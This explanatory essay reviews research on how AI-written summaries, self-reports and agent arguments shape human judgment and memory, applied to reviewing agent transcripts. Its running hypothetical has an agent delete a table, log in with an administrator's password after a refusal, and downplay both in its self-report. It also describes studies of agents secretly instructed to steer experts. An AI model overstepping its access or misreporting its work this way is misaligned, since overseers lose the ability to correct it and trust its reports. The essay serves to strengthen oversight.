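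The experiment in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) did use records of agents' work, but its judges were AI models. Four models decided whether agents had completed their tasks, then judged the same runs again with an added remark from an earlier reviewer. The reviewer claimed no authority, admitted to having "only skimmed this quickly" and leaned towards the opposite verdict. Depending on the collection of runs, between 4% and 15% of correct verdicts became wrong. The rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14% for Qwen3-235B. People may respond differently, but an organisation that gives a model judge a summary along with the transcript should expect some of the same effect.

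### When shoppers read the AI summary first

The most direct human evidence on AI summaries comes from online shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews affect people's opinions of products. They recruited 290 adults in the United States and analysed responses from 278 of them. Each participant imagined buying a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

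Participants evaluated each product in three stages. They first saw its title, picture and description, then read either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and finally read the other. At each stage they rated, on five-point scales, how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The order of the summary and reviews was randomized for each participant and stayed the same for all four products.

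Wang and colleagues also varied whether the summary and the reviews were each favourable. They reversed the judgments in Amazon's real summary by hand, so a camera with fast autofocus in one version had slow autofocus in the other. The favourable reviews had four or five stars and the unfavourable ones had one or two, but participants saw only the text. Each participant saw all four combinations, one per product, and in two of them the summary contradicted the reviews.

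The measure was how far a rating moved in the direction of a text immediately after the participant read it. On average, AI summaries moved people's feelings about a product by 0.64 points and their intention to buy it by 0.61. The position of the summary made a large difference. For feelings, the fitted model for a participant with an average earlier rating is:

shift = 0.387 + 0.503F − 0.232V − 0.362FV

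F is 1 if the summary came before the reviews and 0 if it came after them. V is +1 for a favourable summary and −1 for an unfavourable one. Putting in the four combinations gives these shifts, in points on the five-point scale:

| | Summary before the reviews | Summary after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Favourable summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Averaged over both kinds of summary, reading the summary first added 0.50 points, and the equivalent figure for intention to buy was 0.44. But nearly all of the difference came from unfavourable summaries. The five-point scale may partly explain this. If someone was already at four after reading the seller's description, a favourable summary could raise their score by only one point, while an unfavourable one could lower it by three.

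Reviews, by contrast, moved ratings about as much when people read them second as when they read them first, in an analysis that Wang and colleagues had not planned in advance. Reviews moved feelings by 0.67 points more when they contradicted the summary than when the two agreed, while a contradiction added only 0.08 points to the effect of summaries. This extra effect of reviews was probably larger than 0.67 among people who read the summary first, because the figure also includes people who read the reviews first, before they could know of any contradiction.

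Wang and colleagues interpret these results as anchoring that only the reviews could undo. A less troubling interpretation is also possible, because even a perfectly rational shopper would show some of this pattern. Someone who has read the reviews has little to learn from a summary of them, whereas someone who has read only the summary can still learn a lot from the reviews. The shifts also don't show directly how much of the summary's influence remained at the end, because each was measured right after the shopper read the corresponding text.

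The finding about reviews is fairly encouraging for agent oversight, because it suggests that people revise their opinions when they go on to read the original material. But participants got that material on the next screen, and it consisted of four short reviews. Someone reviewing an agent has to decide to open a transcript that may take days to read, and will usually read a small part of it. Wang and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research showing that people who see an AI summary in their Google results are less likely to click on the links. If a reviewer likewise doesn't open the transcript, it can't correct an opinion formed from the summary.

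Participants also seemed to misjudge what had moved them. When they ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness, the reviews had an average rank of 1.33, against 2.36 for the summaries. Yet in about 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews above the summary when the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. This result is also exploratory, and someone swayed by a summary can still reasonably find the reviews more helpful. Still, it suggests that when a reviewer says "I don't really go by the summary", that is weak evidence that the summary didn't influence them.

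### An agent that argues for one side

Shoppers have no training in judging dog leashes and nothing at stake. Anthropic's trial with professional analysts comes closer to expert work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption.

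The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative using Claude Code. The cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to expand or end it. Expanding the service would be worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The analysts had to make four choices about the analysis, each of which could move the estimate by several percentage points, and then recommend what the board should do.

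Both options were defensible at every point. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for it. The agent was not allowed to falsify data and could change its mind if the evidence clearly went the other way. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options, and a Chinese news account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), gives the results for each:

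| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrolment, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

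Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because a coin flip determined that option, they would have matched it half the time even without any influence, so the 86% overstates the agent's effect. If the agent determined a share s of the choices and the others matched it half the time, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, so s = 0.72. The trial's main registered measure was also 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. It compares how often analysts chose a given option under each outcome of the coin flip.

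The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent was against. The registered estimate was 17 points and fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). By that stage, analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which left less to argue about. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. The agent influenced the conclusion mostly through these earlier decisions, which looked technical.

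In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. These analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and in 6% of those where it agreed. One of them had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. Claude Code built the analysis and then argued against two of the plan's choices. The analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

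Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice in a questionnaire, without access to the conversation. In these explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as the rest (71 versus 73 on a scale of 0 to 100). Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, reports that six participants guessed that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected the coin flips.

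The 15% is easy to overinterpret. The questionnaire asked why the analysts had chosen one option over the other, and it would be natural to answer with reasons without saying who thought of them. An analyst persuaded by the agent's argument might repeat it in good faith while knowing where it came from. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, someone reading a reviewer's well-argued verdict could not tell from the text whether the arguments were the summariser's.

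The trial has other limits. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account, notes that the trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and that the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. An agent without instructions to favour one side chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so the instructions used in the trial are less artificial than they look. If many reviewers use the same summariser, a consistent leaning like this would push all their verdicts in the same direction.

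The largest difference from transcript review is that both of the analysts' options were defensible. Following the agent therefore couldn't make them less accurate, and people with no experience of farming had little reason to resist a sensible argument. Some of a reviewer's questions also have more than one defensible answer, such as whether an agent should have stopped and asked before it used a password. But the trial provides little evidence about questions that the transcript can settle, such as whether anyone gave the agent the password.

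An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues partly fills the gap, because one of its options was designed to be the best. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the study, in which 233 people rated financial or emotional choices before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and they raised the odds that a participant would prefer one by a factor of about 5 to 8. In the financial scenarios, 87% of the people who used the simpler kind of misaligned adviser still called it helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser also used known influence tactics. Again, the participants were ordinary people without a record to check, and the misaligned advisers were set up to mislead them, unlike most summarisers.

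Evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. In Anthropic's trial, neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals using the same agent for a data-science assessment. Participants who delegated more of the work to the agent got further in the assessment, but their solutions were invalid more often. Experts were more willing to get less done so that they could split the problem into parts and check the agent's output. The two results are compatible, because expertise may help people recognise an invalid analysis without giving them a reason to reject a valid one that suits the agent's preference.

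The analysts who used the agent might not have done better without it. Another 11 chose to work without AI, and 6 of them made serious errors of method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The analysts chose whether to use it, so the difference may partly reflect what kind of analyst declines AI help.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can also defer to an AI's verdict for a reason unrelated to what they read first. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of one's own checking or judgment. Wright describes it as deferring to AI verdicts even when they contradict what one thinks. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The Transmitter reports a possible example of missed problems. Fifty professionals read mammograms with and without software that detects signs of cancer, and the six most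 skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. Six readers are a small group, but they may have searched less carefully where the software had found nothing.

Anchoring comes from whatever a reviewer sees first, even a number from a wheel or a pair of dice, whereas automation bias depends on the reviewer's belief that a machine produced the output and can occur at any point. Researchers could separate the two by changing a summary's label or its position. If reviewers defer less to the same summary when it carries a colleague's name, automation bias contributed to their deference. If the summary has less influence when it comes after the transcript, anchoring is the more likely cause, although reviewers who have already read the transcript also need the summary less.

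The shopping experiment looks more like anchoring, since participants said they preferred human reviews and AI summaries had little influence when they came second. The Anthropic trial is harder to classify. The agent stated its view before the analyst did in 77% of the decisions, and many analysts may not have had a view yet, conditions that favor anchoring. But the analysts who abandoned a preference they had already stated can't have anchored on the agent's view, because their own came first. They either deferred to the agent or found its arguments better.

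### Which steps would the reviewer open?

In the invented database migration, the agent wrote in its self-report that it had resolved a "permissions issue" with "existing credentials" and that a table "needed to be restored from backup". A reviewer with a strong automation bias might not open the transcript at all, because the agent said the migration was complete and gave no warning.

An anchored reviewer would open the transcript but use the self-report to choose which steps to read. Step 380 is the obvious place to start, since the missing records are the only loss in the self-report and someone will have to re-enter them. The reviewer would check that the backup had worked and count the missing records. A curious reviewer would go back to see why the table needed restoring and find at step 355 that the agent had deleted it. If people treat a transcript as shoppers treated customer reviews,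 such a plain contradiction would change the reviewer's mind about the self-report, at least about the orders table.

The password is less likely to cause such a surprise. A reviewer who looks up the "permissions issue" will find a refusal at step 212 and a successful login at step 230, which fits the self-report and shows that the agent got past the problem. The reviewer would check steps 213 to 229 only if they wondered whether the agent was entitled to log in that way, and nothing in the self-report gives them a reason to wonder.

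A reviewer who first read the summary for the colleague would probably start with the deletion and the password, and might well read those seventeen steps looking for misconduct. If the agent had opened several configuration files there, this reviewer would be inclined to think it was looking for passwords, although a database migration can require an agent to read the same files. The shopping experiment also suggests that an unfavourable first account has more influence. The two reviewers could therefore both read the transcript and quote it accurately but still disagree about step 230, and only one of them would have looked at the steps that might show whether the agent had asked for permission.

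## How can a later account change what people remember?

A reviewer who studies the transcript before reading any summary avoids anchoring on the summary, but may still read the agent's self-report or a colleague's incident report a few days later and then write the verdict partly from memory. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people often remember an event less accurately after they read or hear a misleading account of it. They call this the misinformation effect.

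### From a verb to a traffic sign

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car accidents and asked after each one how fast the cars had been going. Only the verb in the question varied between students. Those who read that the cars had "smashed" into each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, and those who read "contacted" estimated 31.8. The averages for "collided", "bumped" and "hit" fell in between. The real speed affected the estimates much less. The average estimate was 37.7 for a staged crash at 20 miles per hour, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two crashes at 40.

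The verb may have changed only the students' answers, not their memories. A student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 might have chosen 40 because of the word "smashed". Loftus and Palmer therefore showed another film to 150 students. They asked 50 of them about the speed of cars that "smashed" and 50 about cars that "hit", and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. In the "smashed" group, 16 said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the third. The difference was nine or ten people, and two thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly. But nobody had mentioned glass in the question about speed. Reading in a summary that an agent "wiped" a table might likewise lead a reviewer to remember damage that nobody described.

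In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) then tested what happens when the later text gets a detail wrong. They showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red car turns at a junction and knocks down a pedestrian. Half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and half saw a yield sign. A questionnaire afterwards asked whether another car had passed the red one at the sign, naming either the right sign or the wrong one. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, the students saw two slides side by side and picked the one they had seen before. Of those who had read about the right sign, 75% chose correctly. Of those who had read about the wrong sign, 41% did, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The 34-point gap overstates the harm, though, because the question naming the right sign will have helped some students.

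A larger experiment with 648 students included a group whose questionnaire did not mention a sign. Most students took the test between 20 minutes and a week after seeing the slides. Of those asked the misleading question right after the slides, 46% chose correctly, compared with 31.5% of those asked it just before the test. Students asked just before the test were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so their confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

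By the second day, students who had read nothing about the sign did no better than guessing. Most had little memory of it left to rewrite, so the misleading question probably supplied an answer where they had none. This effect of delay therefore doesn't prove that old memories are easier to rewrite.

In the experiment in this series that most resembles reading a summary, eighty people saw slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph description of it, supposedly by someone who had had much more time to look at the slides. Like someone reading a machine summary, they had reason to believe that the writer knew the material better than they did. The description got some details wrong, such as a shovel leaning against a tree where the slides had shown skis. People chose the right slide 55.3% of the time for details the description got wrong and 70.8% of the time for details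 it left alone.

The basic finding has held up. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, repeated the stop-sign study online with a car accident filmed in the video game Grand Theft Auto, and misled participants again reported the right sign less often. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis, combines 480 studies with 59,079 participants. On average, misinformation lowered accuracy substantially, by 0.735 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.663 to 0.808), but the results varied widely. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with the variance the meta-analysis reports (0.697), 95% of them lie between about −0.9 and 2.4. The average is therefore a poor guide to how strong the effect would be in a new setting such as transcript review.

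### Does the later account replace the memory?

Loftus and colleagues considered two explanations for their results. The misleading question might have altered the memory of the sign, or it might have created a stronger memory that blocked the original one. They admitted that they could not tell from their data which explanation was correct.

In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the experiments didn't show that a later account damages memory. Some people never store a detail, or forget it before they read the later account, and may simply accept what the account says. The original research had evidence that this group could be large. When 90 students filled in a diagram of the accident a few minutes after seeing the slides, only 45% drew or named the right sign, although others may have stored it without drawing it.

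A hypothetical example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose 40 people out of 100 remember a detail and 60 don't. Without a misleading account, the 40 answer correctly and half of the 60 guess correctly, so 70% are right. Now suppose everyone reads a misleading account, and 30 of the 60 who don't remember the detail follow it. The 40 are still right, and half of the remaining 30 guess correctly, so the total falls to 55%. These percentages nearly match those from the experiment with the skis and the shovel, even though nobody's memory changed in this example.

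McCloskey and Zaragoza designed a modified test to separate the two possibilities. Their participants saw slides of a maintenance man repairing a chair with, for example, a hammer, and then read an account that called the tool a screwdriver. In the test, they chose between a hammer and a wrench, which had not appeared in the slides or the account. People who had merely accepted the account couldn't choose the screwdriver, so they had to guess like anyone else who didn't remember the tool. Both groups would then score 70% in the invented example, whereas the misled group would score lower if the account had damaged the memory of the hammer.

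In six experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between misled groups and the others, and they concluded that there was no evidence of damaged memory. The misled groups scored 71.5% on average and the others 74.5%, according to *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994). Each experiment was probably too small to detect a three-point difference, so Payne and colleagues combined 44 results from the modified test, 30 of which were not statistically significant on their own. The combined results did show an effect. People were correct on 71.7% of the details they had been misled about and 75.8% of the rest.

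Four points may sound trivial, but the modified test understates the damage because people who have lost the memory still guess correctly half the time. If people either remember a detail or guess at random, and c is the share of correct answers, then the share r who remember is:

r = 2c − 1

This gives 51.6% without misinformation and 43.4% with it, so roughly one in six people who would have remembered the detail no longer could. The effect also seems larger after a delay. In the results Payne and colleagues list, the average difference was 2.6 points when the test was in the same session and 7.4 points when it was at least a day later. They warn that the experiments with long delays differed in other ways, such as how long people saw each slide. Researchers may also have been reluctant to publish results in which misled people did better.

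People may also remember the right sign but give the wrong one to please the experimenter or because they trust the questionnaire more than their own memory. Loftus and colleagues tested this by telling students afterwards that the questionnaire might have named a different sign from the one they saw. Of 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong slide, only two (12%) now identified both signs correctly. Wiechert and colleagues used a stricter test, in which participants bet points on their answers and so had a reason to report what they believed. The effect became smaller but didn't disappear.

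*Fate of Memory* (1985), a reply to McCloskey and Zaragoza, accepts that choosing the suggested item can reflect compliance, a gap in memory or an altered memory. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) likewise treat damage to memory as one of several mechanisms. The modified test suggests that such damage is real but accounts for only a modest part of the original effect. The mechanism makes little difference to someone reading a reviewer's verdict, which is equally wrong whether the reviewer forgot the administrator's password, never took it in, or remembered it and deferred to the self-report.

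When Wiechert and colleagues reversed the order, giving participants the misleading account before the event, the effect disappeared. They think this supports the view that later information overwrites or blocks earlier memories, though they caution that the order itself may explain the result. If the result holds, reading the transcript after the summary could protect reviewers' memory of it, though the summary might still anchor their judgment. But in 1989 Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson found a misinformation effect in people who read a misleading description before seeing the picture it described, so this protection isn't reliable.

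### Remembering a detail but not where it came from

People can also remember both accounts and confuse them. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people work out where a memory came from. They infer its origin from qualities such as whether they can picture the scene, what they were doing at the time and whether the detail fits with what else they know. Source confusion occurs when they infer wrongly and take a detail from a later account for something they saw in the original.

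If that is what happens, asking people where they learned a detail should reduce the error, because it makes them examine the memory instead of going by familiarity. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, tested the same people with and without that question. The 180 students watched slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet and then read an account of it, supposedly by a graduate student whose writing style they had to judge. For half of them, the account got seven details wrong. When the students had to choose between the true detail and the false one, the misled group chose wrongly 44% of the time and the others 29%. When they had to say where they had come across each detail, the misled group attributed the false ones to the slides 30% of the time and the others 23%, so the gap between the groups was 7 points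 instead of 15.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since the question about sources came second and "the first test" was one of the possible answers. Some students may have chosen it because they had met the detail there most recently. Two details, a display of shoes and some green vegetables, were invented in the misleading account and did not appear on the first test. Asking about sources helps, but the misled students still claimed to have seen these details in the slides 24% and 32% of the time, compared with 8% for the others.

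Transcript review may make source confusion more likely. Someone who saw slides and read a text can try to picture the sign to work out whether they saw it or only read about it. A reviewer has read both the transcript and the summary, often on the same screen and partly in the same words, so there are fewer differences to help tell the two apart. Most facts in an accurate summary will also appear in the transcript, and this overlap may also cause confusion. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* reports three experiments on whether an earlier memory test protects people from being misled by a later account. The earlier test reduced source confusion when every item had a single origin, but increased it when some items had appeared in several sources. A reviewer who writes down what they remember of a transcript before opening the summary is in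 the second situation. The fifty-year meta-analysis found no reliable effect of earlier testing on average, which is consistent with testing sometimes helping and sometimes harming.

### Whether the reader notices

People can more easily reject a false statement if they notice that it conflicts with what they remember. Tousignant and colleagues tested this with the slides of the wallet theft, which showed a friend of the victim with red hair. The account gave her short, curly black hair. When asked, 11% of the students told to read the account slowly mentioned the conflict, and none of those told to read it fast did. In a further experiment with 180 students, 63% of the slow readers later chose the right hair colour, compared with 48% of the fast readers.

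These numbers support the idea, but accuracy improved by 15 points, which is more than the idea would predict. If careful reading worked only by making 11% of people notice the error, it could improve accuracy by 11 points at most, and by about 6 if those people would otherwise have done as well as the fast readers. With about 90 people in each group, the true improvement could be anywhere from 1 to 29 points, so chance may explain the difference. Some slow readers may also have noticed something odd without mentioning it. Nearly nine out of ten slow readers, at almost 11 seconds a sentence, reported no conflict over the hair.

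Several other influences make sense if noticing matters:

- **Delay.** Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, report that people accept misinformation more readily when it arrives long after the event, perhaps because a faded memory gives them less to compare it with.
- **Minor details.** *Qualities of the Unreal* (1986) lists details that don't stand out among the conditions that strengthen the effect. The traffic sign was a minor detail of an accident in which a car hit someone.
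- **Placement in the sentence.** In an earlier experiment by Loftus, more people falsely remembered a moustache when a question mentioned it in passing ("the intruder who was tall and had a moustache") than when the question was about the moustache.

The phrase "existing credentials" in the database migration self-report meets all of these conditions if a reviewer reads it days after studying the transcript. It comes at the end of a sentence about something else, describes a single login and doesn't flatly contradict the transcript. A reviewer who only vaguely remembers the administrator's password would find nothing in the phrase that clearly conflicts with that memory.

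Loftus reported in 1979 that people rejected glaring errors in a later account, and that one such error made them more sceptical of the rest. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance. In *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?* (2025), Loftus acknowledges that neither result replicated. Overseers may therefore be less likely than expected to reject an obvious mistake in a summary, or to become more sceptical of the subtler details around it.

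Repetition strengthens the effect too. Karen Mitchell and Maria Zaragoza showed people a film of a burglary and a police chase, then introduced false details through questions either once or three times. According to the 2025 review by Loftus and her co-authors, people were more likely to accept details they had met repeatedly, especially if the details came in different forms, such as text and speech. A reviewer can easily meet a false statement about an agent several times. If a summariser copies "existing credentials" from the agent's self-report, a triage tool copies it from the summary and a colleague mentions it in a meeting, the reviewer has met one agent's wording four times.

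Distrust of the source offers some protection, but it may not last. People often forget who told them something before they forget what they were told, and psychologists call the delayed influence the sleeper effect. A reviewer may sensibly discount a self-report on the day they read it because the agent was describing its own work. A month later, they may remember a routine login but forget that only the agent described it that way. Warnings about misinformation also reduce its effect, according to the fifty-year meta-analysis.

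### Memory for texts, and accounts that someone withdraws

Most of these experiments used slides or films for the original event, whereas reviewers read both the transcript and the summary. In a 1977 study by Dooling and Christiaansen, people read a passage about a person and later learned that it was about someone famous. This distorted their memory of the passage, and the name had more influence when they learned it before a long delay than just before the test, the opposite of the traffic sign result. Loftus and colleagues could not explain the difference, but noted that people already know a lot about a famous person, while the sign was a single minor detail.

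A reviewer could encounter either kind of information. The phrase "existing credentials" replaces one detail, but a remark that this was "one of those runs where the agent covered up a failure" lets the reviewer fill gaps in memory with behaviour typical of such runs. If the result for prose also applies to transcripts, an early remark like this could do more harm than one made the day before the verdict.

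Research on corrections has also mostly used text. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet had contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Most readers could recall the correction. Yet when they answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions, many still mentioned the paint and gas. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It differs from the misinformation effect because these readers remembered what the reports said but kept reasoning from a statement they knew had been withdrawn.

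People probably kept relying on the paint and gas because these explained the fire and the correction gave no other cause. Johnson and Seifert found that the paint and gas had less influence when the later report also gave evidence of another cause, such as arson.

*Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 sets of results from 6,878 people, found that corrections have a large effect (1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations) but leave much of the false belief in place (0.75 to 1.06). More of it persisted when people had come up with reasons to support the false claim. The studies concern attitudes and beliefs in general, so the exact numbers may not apply to incident reports. But a reviewer who has defended a finding in a meeting or a draft has already come up with reasons to support it, which made false beliefs harder to correct in these studies.

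Suppose a reviewer read in the first summary of the migration that an administrator had approved the extra access, and a week later the company withdrew the summary with a note that it "contained errors about authorisation". The reviewer would know that the approval was in doubt, but would still need an explanation for how the agent got into the billing tables, and the approval would be the only one they had read. If the company added to the note that the agent had found the password in a configuration file, the reviewer would have a different explanation.

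## Do AI-written summaries change what people remember?

In the older memory experiments, psychologists wrote the misleading accounts themselves. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) repeated the stop-sign experiment with summaries written by language models. They first counted the mistakes two models made when summarising a video of an accident, then tested whether one wrong detail in a summary would change what people remembered of the video.

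### Twenty summaries of a car accident

The researchers used two 25-second videos made in Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The only real difference is the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a detailed account of the study, OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each video five times. The researchers told the models to write at least 300 words, stick to the facts, stay neutral and not guess or make things up.

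All 20 summaries contained mistakes, with between seven and 21 in each:

| Mistake | Summaries that contained it |
|---|---|
| Any omission | 20 |
| No mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 19 |
| Inaccuracy about a minor detail | 18 |
| Inaccuracy about a critical detail | 13 |
| Invented material | 12 |

On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. They also added false ones, including extra pedestrians, extra vehicles and erratic driving. In one summary, the pedestrian shifted position slightly without entering the road.

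These bad results come from a single scene. Two models made 20 attempts at nearly the same video, and a model that misread the impact once would probably misread it every time, so the 95% doesn't estimate how often models miss the main event of a video in general. Some of the invented material may also be padding, because the prompt asked for a lot of text. At 250 words a minute, 300 words take 72 seconds to read, almost three times as long as the video.

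Agent transcripts are also easier for a model to read than video. Models generally process a video as a series of still images, and a collision can fall between two of them or look like something else. In a transcript, the command that deletes a table is written out. The audit of customer-service calls, where summaries left out about a third of the kinds of action staff took, is a better guide to omissions in summaries of agent runs.

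### The road sign, a day or two later

In the second part of the study, 331 people each watched one of the two videos. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions, such as whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign. Sim and colleagues analysed the answers of 328 people after checking that they had paid attention.

The researchers made the misleading summaries by taking AI-written summaries, cutting the sentences about details that differed between the videos, and inserting sentences from other AI-written summaries. Someone who had seen a stop sign therefore read about a yield sign, or vice versa. This is a sensible way to test memory, because the models' own summaries differed from each other in many ways. But as SmarterArticles points out, the test doesn't show whether the models' own mistakes would distort memory in the same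 way. The most common serious mistake was leaving out the collision, and an omission may affect memory differently from a wrong road sign.

Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 29 to 48 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With about 164 people in the misleading-summary group, 44.8% is too close to 50% to say with confidence that they did worse than a coin toss, as SmarterArticles does.

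### Help and harm in one number

An accurate summary can help people who have forgotten the sign, so the 38.8-point difference combines that help with the harm of a false summary. Measuring the harm alone would require comparing people who read the false summary with people who read none, but the paper's abstract and the press reports mention no group without a summary.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a share r of the participants remember the sign and always answer correctly, whatever they read. Of the others, a share f follow the summary and the rest guess. The proportions of correct answers after an accurate summary (A) and a misleading one (M) are then:

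A = r + (1 − r)f + (1 − r)(1 − f)/2

M = r + (1 − r)(1 − f)/2

Adding the two lines gives A + M = 1 + r, so r = 0.836 + 0.448 − 1 = 0.284. Subtracting the second from the first gives A − M = (1 − r)f, so f = 0.388 ÷ 0.716 = 0.542. In other words, 28.4% of people remember the sign, and 54.2% of the rest follow the summary. Out of every 100 people, the correct answers would be:

| | Correct after an accurate summary | Correct after a misleading summary |
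|---|---|---|
| 28.4 who remember the sign | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| 38.8 who follow the summary | 38.8 | 0 |
| 32.8 who guess | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Total | 83.6 | 44.8 |

The model reproduces both results exactly without assuming that anyone loses a memory. Without a summary, the 28.4% would still be right and half of the other 71.6% would guess correctly, for a total of 64.2%. Half of the 38.8-point difference would then come from the accurate summary raising that total, and half from the misleading one lowering it.

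The same scores also fit a very different explanation. Suppose 67.2% of people remember the sign, the rest guess and are right half the time, and an accurate summary has no effect. The score is then 83.6% with an accurate summary or with none. If the misleading summary makes 38.8% of all the people, more than half of those who remembered, switch to the false sign, the score falls to 44.8%. The whole difference between the two scores is then harm caused by the misleading summary.

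The two groups' scores fit both explanations, but testing a third group without a summary could have shown which is right. That group would have scored about 64% under the first explanation and 84% under the second. The first is probably closer to the truth, because it would be odd if a summary persuaded people who remembered the sign but had no effect on people who didn't. In the 1978 experiments, people who had read nothing about the sign did no better than guessing by the second day, although they had seen slides instead of a video.

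SmarterArticles favors the second explanation, arguing that people had not forgotten the video, because 96.6% of them knew whether the scene took place by day or at night, and that they had replaced one detail with the summary's version. But someone can easily notice that it is daytime and never look at the road sign. Some summaries may also have mentioned the daylight, in which case people could have answered from the text. The study therefore does not help settle the dispute over whether a later account overwrites a memory.

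The two stories have different consequences for someone reviewing agent transcripts. Suppose a reviewer reads the database migration transcript on Monday and a summary of it on Tuesday. If the first story is right, a reviewer who took in the administrator's password on Monday is fairly safe from being misled about it, and the risk is mainly to the many details that nobody can retain from a 400-step run. Taking notes on the important steps on Monday would help a great deal. If the second story is right, even a reviewer who clearly remembered the password on Monday could be wrong about it on Wednesday. Under either story, a reviewer's memory after reading a summary is weak evidence about any detail the summary covers.

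The summary may also have helped. In the first story, people who don't remember reasonably rely on the summary as the best information they have, so a false summary misleads the same kind of people a true one helps.

### Does it help to know that an AI wrote it?

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that the label made no difference, and that people who trusted AI less or were more familiar with it were misled just as much. This is discouraging because many products carry a notice that AI wrote the text and may have made mistakes.

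However, Neuroscience News's claim that the label offered "zero cognitive defense" is too strong. If the participants were split evenly, about 82 people read a misleading summary under each label. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 15 percentage points in either direction. The experiment is good evidence that a label doesn't remove an effect of 38.8 points, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

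Most people who followed the summary probably did so because it was the only description they had of a sign they could not recall, rather than because of automation bias. If they had followed it because a machine wrote it, the AI label should have made them follow it more often, but it apparently didn't.

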